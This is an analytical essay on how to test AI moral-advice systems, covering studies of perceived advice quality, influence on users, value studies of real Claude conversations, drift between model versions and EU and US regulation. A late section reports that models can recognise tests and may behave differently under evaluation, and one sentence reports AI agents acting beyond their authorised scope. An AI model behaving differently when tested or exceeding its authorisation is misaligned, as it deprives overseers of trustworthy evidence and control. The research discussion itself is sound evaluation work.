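GPT-4 passed the comparative test. Across the ten pairs, participants on average agreed with GPT-4 about two more times than with the student, and found GPT-4 the more intelligent about three more times than the student. They didn't find either more compassionate. The researchers then revealed that a machine had written one answer in each pair. In nine of the ten pairs, participants identified GPT-4's answer more often than chance, so it failed the original test, possibly because its answers seemed better.

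This is weak evidence that GPT-4 gives correct moral advice. Hardly anyone defends armed robbery, and both answers about it called it wrong, so participants were comparing explanations rather than verdicts. GPT-4's answers were also a quarter longer on average, and 70 per cent of participants said they noticed differences in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style. The sample is also only ten answers, however many people rate them. Even if everyone accepted all ten as correct, the zero-failure bound would exclude only failure rates above 26 per cent.

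### Comparisons with an ethics columnist

Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a more demanding comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults first rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants. Another 900 people then rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its advantage.

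In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read an answer quickly may have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. He sees no reason to trust their average rating over Appiah's judgement.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly address this by including academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. They used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column and showed GPT-4 one of his replies so that its style would be similar to his. Asked to choose the more useful advice without knowing the source, participants picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were so few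 of them that the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

In the main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6 per cent of those asked before seeing any advice said they would prefer a human expert to an AI. Among those who saw both pieces of advice, 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's when they knew the sources and 46.3 per cent when they did not. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. This is plausible, but the groups also answered different questions. The first group said whose advice they would want to receive, while the others said which of two pieces was more useful.

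None of these ratings measures correctness. If a missed dose is dangerous and two advisers both tell the carer to wait until morning, she can still prefer the one who puts it more clearly. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. Preferences over 20 or 50 dilemmas also can't rule out occasional disastrous advice. An assistant that readers usually prefer to Appiah may still be seriously wrong once in 100 answers, and the home assistant has to be seriously wrong far less often than that.

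### What advice does to people's judgements

Shortly after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others against it. They kept three of each and showed one of the six to each participant, who then judged a version of the trolley problem. Some participants had to decide whether to divert the trolley, and others whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT in half of the conditions and to an unnamed moral adviser in the other half.

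People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it in both dilemmas. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger in the bridge dilemma, but here the majority approved when the advice favoured it and disapproved when the advice opposed it. Participants were mostly unaware of this influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, yet the judgements they said they would have made still varied with the advice they had read. A developer therefore can't find out from carers' own reports how much her assistant influences them.

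The size of the effect could be quite different in a real home. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Tired carers may resemble the participants who were excluded. Every participant also received advice, so the results show how answers differed between people given opposite recommendations, not how many people changed their minds. Newer models may handle the trolley problem more consistently, but Libert and colleagues found in 2026 that a paraphrase could reverse the usual verdict of several current models.

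*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more open to influence, whether or not they trusted AI. If this holds for carers, those most worried about making a mistake may be the least likely to notice when the assistant is wrong.

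Telling people that advice comes from a machine is a mild form of warning, and it had little effect in Krügel and colleagues' experiment. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Its participants read answers to moral and everyday questions, written by people or by two old GPT-3.5 models, and guessed the source correctly 64 per cent of the time for one model and 71 per cent for the other. They agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had really written them. But these participants judged the source themselves, whereas Krügel and colleagues assigned the label at random. They may have decided that an answer came from a machine because they disliked it, in which case the belief didn't cause the disagreement.

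These experiments show that people don't reliably screen out the influence of moral advice. They don't measure what share of bad advice people catch, because the trolley problem has no agreed answer by which to judge the advice.

### When people disagree

Advice is probably most useful when people are unsure what to do, and that is also when models represent human opinion least well. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers say whether they behaved acceptably. They had a model rewrite the posts so that other models would be less likely to recognise them. The resulting dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma.

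The researchers gave each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the readers' share. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. When at least 90 per cent of readers agreed with each other, the models came close to the human figures. When readers were almost evenly split, the gap for the GPT models rose to about 34 points. If readers were split exactly in half, a gap of that size would mean that the model gave one verdict about 84 per cent of the time. The verdict the models favoured was usually that the person had behaved acceptably.

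The models also justified their verdicts with a narrower set of values than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in all the justifications into 60 groups. The ten most common groups accounted for 81.6 per cent of the mentions in the models' justifications, but only 35.2 per cent in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent for the models and 5.5 per cent for people. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since the researchers compared a few models with many readers. But a carer who consults the same assistant every day also relies on one model rather than many people. She may hear a great deal about the woman's autonomy and much less about, for example, how a decision will affect her daughter.

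Russo and colleagues gave models a sample of the values people tend to mention on the topic, which improved the match between the models' verdicts and people's by 64.3 per cent. But it isn't clear that an adviser should aim for a perfect match. If readers are evenly divided, a model that matches them perfectly will tell one carer that an act is acceptable and the next that it isn't, which is the inconsistency that Krügel and colleagues criticise. It would be better to tell both carers that reasonable people disagree and explain why, but a measure based on yes-or-no verdicts gives no credit for such an answer.

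### The advising assistant's 30,000 cases

The advising version of the home assistant gives 10 pieces of advice a day, so the limit of one serious failure in 1,000 days allows one harmful result in 10,000 pieces of advice. If the carer follows all the advice, at most 1 in 10,000 pieces may be seriously wrong. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 cases with no serious error. At ten minutes a case, a panel would need about 5,000 hours to judge them.

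If the carer catches a share *c* of the bad advice, only the remaining 1 − *c* does harm. The number of clean cases needed is then about

3 × 10,000 × (1 − *c*)

| Share of bad advice the carer catches | Highest acceptable rate of bad advice | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 30 per cent | 1 in 7,000 | about 21,000 |
| 90 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

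The carer's vigilance can therefore change the amount of testing needed tenfold, so the developer has to measure it. One way is to give carers simulated decisions in which some of the advice is seriously wrong. If they catch 27 of 30 planted mistakes, their measured catch rate is 90 per cent, but with so few mistakes the true rate could be as low as 73 per cent. If the developer divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of a mistaken claim equally between this estimate and the test of the assistant, she needs about 9,800 clean cases rather than 3,000.

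This assumes that the 30 results are independent. If each of ten carers judges 30 planted mistakes, the developer has 300 results, but they aren't independent, because some carers are more careful than others. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same carer, the 300 give only about as much information as 31 independent results. She would learn more by recruiting 100 carers and giving each three mistakes to judge.

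The planted mistakes must also resemble the assistant's real ones. Almost any carer would reject advice to double the dose after each refusal, but she is much less likely to catch a mistake caused by an error in her own description. If she misses a refusal made by gesture, she will tell the assistant that there was none, and its wrong advice will seem right to her.

The developer has to record how often carers follow sound advice as well as how often they catch bad advice. A carer who ignores the assistant completely catches all its bad advice, so by the formula her assistant would need no testing, even though it would be useless to her.

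Advice can also turn a sound judgement into a bad one. Suppose carers get 190 of 200 simulated decisions right both with and without the assistant. The assistant may still have corrected eight mistakes and caused eight new ones. To find out, the developer can ask carers for a first decision, show them the advice and then ask for a final decision. Committing to a first decision could make carers more careful or more stubborn, so the developer should also randomly assign some carers to see the advice straight away and others to see none.

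### Whether advisers need less testing

When the carer catches nothing, the advising assistant needs about 30,000 clean cases and the acting assistant needs about 600,000. The whole difference comes from the number of choices, since the adviser makes 10 a day and the acting assistant makes 200. It therefore does not support the common assumption that a system needs less testing if a person makes the final decision. If the adviser also gave 200 pieces of advice a day and the carer followed them all, it would need about 600,000 cases too. At that rate, the carer would have to catch 95 per cent of the bad advice to bring the number down to 30,000.

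Advisers also tend to cover more subjects, since most users of a general chatbot, unlike a trained carer, have no reason to keep to one. An overall failure rate can then hide poor performance on one subject. If 1 per cent of all questions concern money and the assistant gives seriously wrong advice on 1 in 100 of them, these failures make up only 1 in 10,000 pieces of advice. Someone who asks almost entirely about money would still get seriously wrong advice about 1 time in 100. To support the limit of 1 in 10,000 separately for 20 subjects, the developer would need 20 sets of 30,000 cases, or 600,000 again.

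The number of users matters for a different reason. Suppose each home meets a certain situation once in ten years, and the assistant always gives seriously wrong advice in it. For any one family, that is well within the limit of one failure in 1,000 days. In 10,000 homes, the same failure would happen about 1,000 times a year. A random sample of 30,000 pieces of advice represents only 3,000 days and would have about a 44 per cent chance of missing the situation. Ten thousand human advisers would make plenty of mistakes too, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one. Widely sold systems that act have this problem too, but general-purpose advisers already have enormous audiences. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about a billion messages a day and warns that any moral leaning it has could affect society as a whole.

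Influence can also build up during a conversation. In the trolley experiment, people read a single answer, whereas a carer can argue with the assistant for half an hour. If she has a 90 per cent chance of rejecting a bad suggestion each time she hears it, and the assistant makes it four times, the chance that she rejects it all four times is only 66 per cent, assuming each decision is independent. Such influence can last. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, short exchanges with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the reduction persisted two months later. That change was an improvement because the beliefs were false, but an assistant that gives bad moral advice might be equally persuasive.

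The human check therefore justifies less testing only when the developer has measured how well that check works for the users and subjects in question. A few thousand test cases may be enough for an assistant used by a professional carer who asks ten questions a day about four medicines and knows the person in their care well. An anxious relative who asks a general chatbot about everything may need one tested almost as thoroughly as a system that acts.

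### What an adviser's tests must add

The clean cases show only how often the recommendation is seriously wrong. An adviser also gives reasons, and good ones can help the carer catch a mistake. If the assistant recommends waiting because the missed tablet is a vitamin, she can see that it has confused the vitamin with the heart tablet. But reasons can also make bad advice more convincing. Krügel and colleagues describe ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep, and people followed them anyway. *MoReBench* scores the reasons in a model's advice without showing them to anyone who has to act on them. The developer could show the planted mistakes to two groups of carers, one with the assistant's reasons and one without, and compare how many each group catches.

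Advisers often work from incomplete descriptions. A carer may write only that "she won't take her tablet," without saying which tablet it is or whether the woman understands the risk. Snoswell and colleagues found that published evaluations rarely test whether a model notices such gaps. A developer can write such tests by removing one decisive fact from a complete case. The assistant passes if it asks for the missing fact or explains how its advice depends on that fact. The developer should test the complete case too, because an assistant that always asks another question before giving advice would otherwise get full marks.

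Tests also have to include questions on which reasonable people disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts. It needed a definite answer to every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A developer who writes a single right answer for every test case can't account for disagreement either. She could instead ask 20 nurses, patients and relatives to judge each case first. If they split 11 to 9, the assistant should present both options and explain what might decide between them. If 19 agree, it should give clear advice, because an assistant that calls every question controversial doesn't help a carer. Krügel and colleagues also suggest that chatbots give arguments on both sides, but they warn that a chatbot may not recognise an everyday dilemma as one. The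 test cases should therefore not tell the assistant that a question is contested, so that they test whether it notices.

Finally, the developer has to test what the carer decides. It should count the seriously wrong decisions carers make after advice and compare that number with how many similar carers make without it. The assistant should write exactly as the finished product will. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that displays of confidence and emotion make a model seem more like a person to users, so carers might treat a bare recommendation differently from the same advice in a warm and confident voice. The carers should also be as busy as they are at work. Even then, an afternoon's simulation can't show how closely they will read the assistant's advice after six months of finding nothing wrong with it.

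## Systems in use, and what regulators ask for

A developer who observes her assistant in real homes can see situations that an afternoon's simulation won't include, such as a week when the carer is ill and a neighbour takes over. These situations arise whether or not a tester thought of them, and she can see how common each one is instead of guessing.

Real use also produces evidence quickly. Supporting the acting assistant's limit of one serious failure in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days without one, which 1,000 homes produce in three days. But if the assistant only just meets the limit, those 3,000 days will include about three serious failures, all affecting real people. Someone also has to notice them. A woman who unknowingly swallows a hidden tablet can't complain about it, and if the assistant doesn't mention a dangerous missed dose, its transcripts may contain no trace of the failure.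 Three days per home would also show nothing about how the assistant behaves after a month.

### Values in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two large studies of real conversations. The first, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended on interpretation and not mainly on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and labelled the values that seemed to guide each reply.

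Claude expressed 3,307 different values in the conversations studied. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9 per cent, but three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Claude supported the user's own values in about 43 per cent of conversations and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. It usually resisted most strongly when someone wanted harmful or unethical material.

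A developer could use such counts to decide which considerations her test cases should include. The counts don't measure how often the system fails, because a reply can express a good value and still apply it badly. For example, an assistant might endorse a patient's autonomy but mistake a confused refusal for a considered one.

The study also found behaviour that nobody had set out to test. A few replies expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01 per cent of conversations, or roughly 30 each. These led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. However, the privacy method discards any feature found in only one or a few conversations. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen kinds of failure depends on the kinds that appear exactly once, so a developer who receives only the filtered results can't calculate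 it.

### Signs of harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically her own or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One example is a user who keeps asking Claude for moral verdicts on a partner and accepts them without question.

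One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe":

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
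| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about health care and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software | under 1% |

Software accounted for about 40 per cent of the conversations, so an average over all of them would be a poor guide to an assistant that talks about family and health. A conversation can also get a moderate rating because the user hands over many decisions, even if each answer is sensible, so the percentages aren't rates of bad advice.

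Users' ratings wouldn't have exposed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted on values that weren't their own. A developer who waits for complaints may therefore hear only from people who have already realised something went wrong.

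### What an automated classifier misses

The screening step in Sharma and colleagues' study kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and the rest never reached the second model. Over 95 per cent of that model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is close enough to describe broad patterns, but a rating one level too low records a severe case as moderate.

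False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent means about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

Other failures can't be found in a single transcript. The study examined each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who expressed regret in a later one. It found no confirmed cases of users adopting value judgements that weren't their own, which Sharma and colleagues attribute partly to the method. In the home, the carer's conversation with the assistant won't show that the woman turned her head away from the tablet.

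Using Claude to judge Claude adds a further risk. Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, though it may also better understand the principles behind the replies. An assistant that doesn't notice its own silent refusals as it makes them may also miss them when it reviews the record.

The developer could send nurses to a random sample of homes and compare what they see with what the classifier flags. If the nurses find ten serious failures and the classifier had flagged six of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 30 per cent, so there could be more than three times as many failures as it reports.

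### Why a test result expires

The results of even a perfect test apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Dennis and colleagues list the parts of a chatbot that can change while its name stays the same: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), safety policies, default settings, hidden instructions and attached tools.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that undisclosed changes of this kind are pervasive. It reports hourly checks, over more than four months, on 189 connections through which other software uses language models. The connections covered ten providers, and for one of them the method detected an average of 2.2 changes per connection per year.

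Some changes affect behaviour a great deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Answers can also shift from day to day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores for presidential actions differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The chatbots could search the web, so changes in the news rather than in the models may explain the difference. Either way, the different answer would affect a family.

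An upgrade can change an assistant's priorities without making it obviously better or worse. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares three models in 309,815 conversations, adjusting for task, topic and the values users expressed. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deferring to users, while its successor, Opus 4.7, leaned towards caution. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Opus 4.6 about 59 per cent of the time.

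The values expressed in Claude's replies also varied with language. The replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Tests in English may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant will respond in Arabic.

### Measuring what has changed

Dennis and colleagues recommend that testers record the version and date of the system they tested and its full configuration, including the hidden instructions, the settings that control randomness, the limit on how much text the model can take in, and any tools. If nobody can preserve the exact version, testers should store its outputs and repeat the test at different times. They can then report *drift*, a measure of how much the behaviour has changed.

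The wording of the questions also has to stay the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of a course of action and when asked whether it opposed it. If a tester switched from one form to the other between rounds, an unchanged model would appear to have reversed its view.

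*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between version *t* of a system and the next version:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. *D* is the probability that the update changes this type. If an update changes it in 30 of the developer's 3,000 stored cases, *D* is about 1 per cent, and her panel can start by reading those 30.

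The measure needs a baseline because the same version of a model can give different answers to the same case. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared repeated answers from the same versions and found disagreement rates of 2.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4. At 7 per cent, the answers to about 210 of the 3,000 cases would change without any update. *D* also does not account for the content of an answer. If both versions reply to a visitor but only the new one reveals the woman's heart condition, the measure records no change. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring correctness and adding new cases to the stored ones.

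A developer can't easily use a low drift score to extend a claim about the old version to the new one. If the old version fails in at most a share *p* of situations, and the new one behaves differently in at most a share *d*, then the new one fails in at most *p* + *d*. The acting assistant's limit is 1 in 200,000. Splitting this equally between *p* and *d* would require about 1.2 million cases without a failure for the old version and another 1.2 million without a relevant change for the new one. Testing the new version from scratch takes only 600,000 cases.

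### Which changes should trigger retesting

A full test after every change would be expensive. If the advising assistant's model changed 2.2 times a year, the panel would spend about 11,000 hours a year judging 30,000 cases each time. No accepted rule says which changes justify the cost, but a developer could reasonably begin with these:

| What changes | What becomes doubtful | Response |
|---|---|---|
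| The model's weights | The whole failure rate | Full retest |
| Hidden instructions or settings | Potentially the whole failure rate | Stored and fresh cases first, then a full retest if moral choices change |
| Tools or permissions | Claims about what the assistant can't do | Tests of every new action it can take |
| Users, language or setting | Whether the sample matches use | A new sample from the new domain |
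| How closely the carer checks advice | The share of mistakes she catches | A new measurement of that share |

The second row is a compromise, because a short test can't rule out a small increase in rare failures. Someone has to accept that remaining risk or pay for the full test.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets set safety and performance standards. This works if the developer can decide when to adopt the update. But when another company hosts the model, the developer may not know it has changed.

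The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* could alert the developer when a model changes. It tracks the probabilities that the model assigns to a single next token, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. An alert doesn't show whether the change affects a moral choice, but the developer can use it to decide when to run her stored cases.

### Systems that recognise a test

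A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Two of the co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each model judged which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413 did) and which came from real use (333 did). The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

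These models answered a direct question, so the results don't show how often they would notice a test unprompted or behave differently because of it. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that mentions of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other experiments they cite, researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

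Suppose the advising assistant recognises four out of five test cases as tests and never makes a serious mistake in those. If it makes no serious mistakes in 30,000 cases, only the 6,000 it didn't recognise are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Moral dilemmas with two clearly stated options are probably easy to recognise as tests, so making the cases more like real conversations could help more than adding thousands of the same kind.

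Observing a system in use can help show whether it behaves differently than it did in tests, because a developer can compare the failure rates. Good test results alone are not enough reassurance. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and earlier testing had not prevented these failures.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places its main testing duties on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

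Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. This is close to fixing a tolerated failure rate in advance, and it stops a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. But the article sets no threshold or confidence level. One developer could choose a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 choices and another 1 in 200,000, which would take 200 times as many test cases without a failure to support. An authority could object that the weaker limit doesn't suit the system's purpose, but it couldn't point to a number in the Act.

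Article 9 also concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which cover less than morality does. Hiding a tablet after a clear refusal would surely count as such a risk, but a humiliating remark in front of a visitor might not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. The article sets no minimum share of the system's mistakes that overseers must catch.

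Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed use that poses no significant risk of harm, including when the system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception can cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improvements to something a person has already finished, but never systems that profile people. Developers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies and must document their assessment.

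A system meant to help someone decide would have trouble qualifying for the exception. The home assistant influences carers' decisions when they follow its advice, and they have little reason to use it if they don't. The exception also applies only to the uses in Annex III, so the assistant can't qualify if it is high-risk because it is a medical device.

After a system goes on sale, Article 72 requires its developer to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, in proportion to the risks. The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. These rules allow for test results becoming out of date, but they leave the developer to decide how many homes to observe and how many failures should prompt her to act.

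### The American exception for advice that a clinician can review

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some software that gives medical advice from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions for exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The software must work with medical information without analysing medical images or signals, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

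The FDA's guidance suggests describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and what information is missing. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, because a clinician wouldn't have time to review it. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

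The American exception depends on whether the clinician can review the advice, whereas the European one depends on whether the system influences the decision. Software that persuades nearly every clinician could qualify in the United States if it explains its advice well enough, but it would hardly meet the European condition. The American rule doesn't require evidence that clinicians catch mistakes. In the calculation for advising systems, clinicians would have to catch nearly all mistakes to justify removing the need for clean cases.

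Language models make the review harder because a clinician can check whether the stated reasons support the advice, but not whether those reasons produced the advice or whether the model will use them for the next patient.

The exception covers software that advises professionals, so it could apply to the home assistant if a nurse used it, but not if the woman's daughter did. It wouldn't cover the version that acts rather than advises.

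### Who chooses the number

Neither set of rules specifies a numerical threshold for moral competence. In Europe, the developer chooses the threshold. An outside assessor may examine her choice if the system is a regulated product, and authorities can challenge it after sale. Technical standards may eventually make the threshold more specific. Under the American exception, the developer decides whether her software meets the conditions, and the clinician then decides whether to trust each recommendation.

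Neither law requires the developer to consult the woman or her family, who live with the failures, before setting the tolerated failure rate. A care company that buys thousands of assistants could write a stricter limit into its contract and demand the test results, but a single family will usually have to accept the developer's number, if the developer publishes one.
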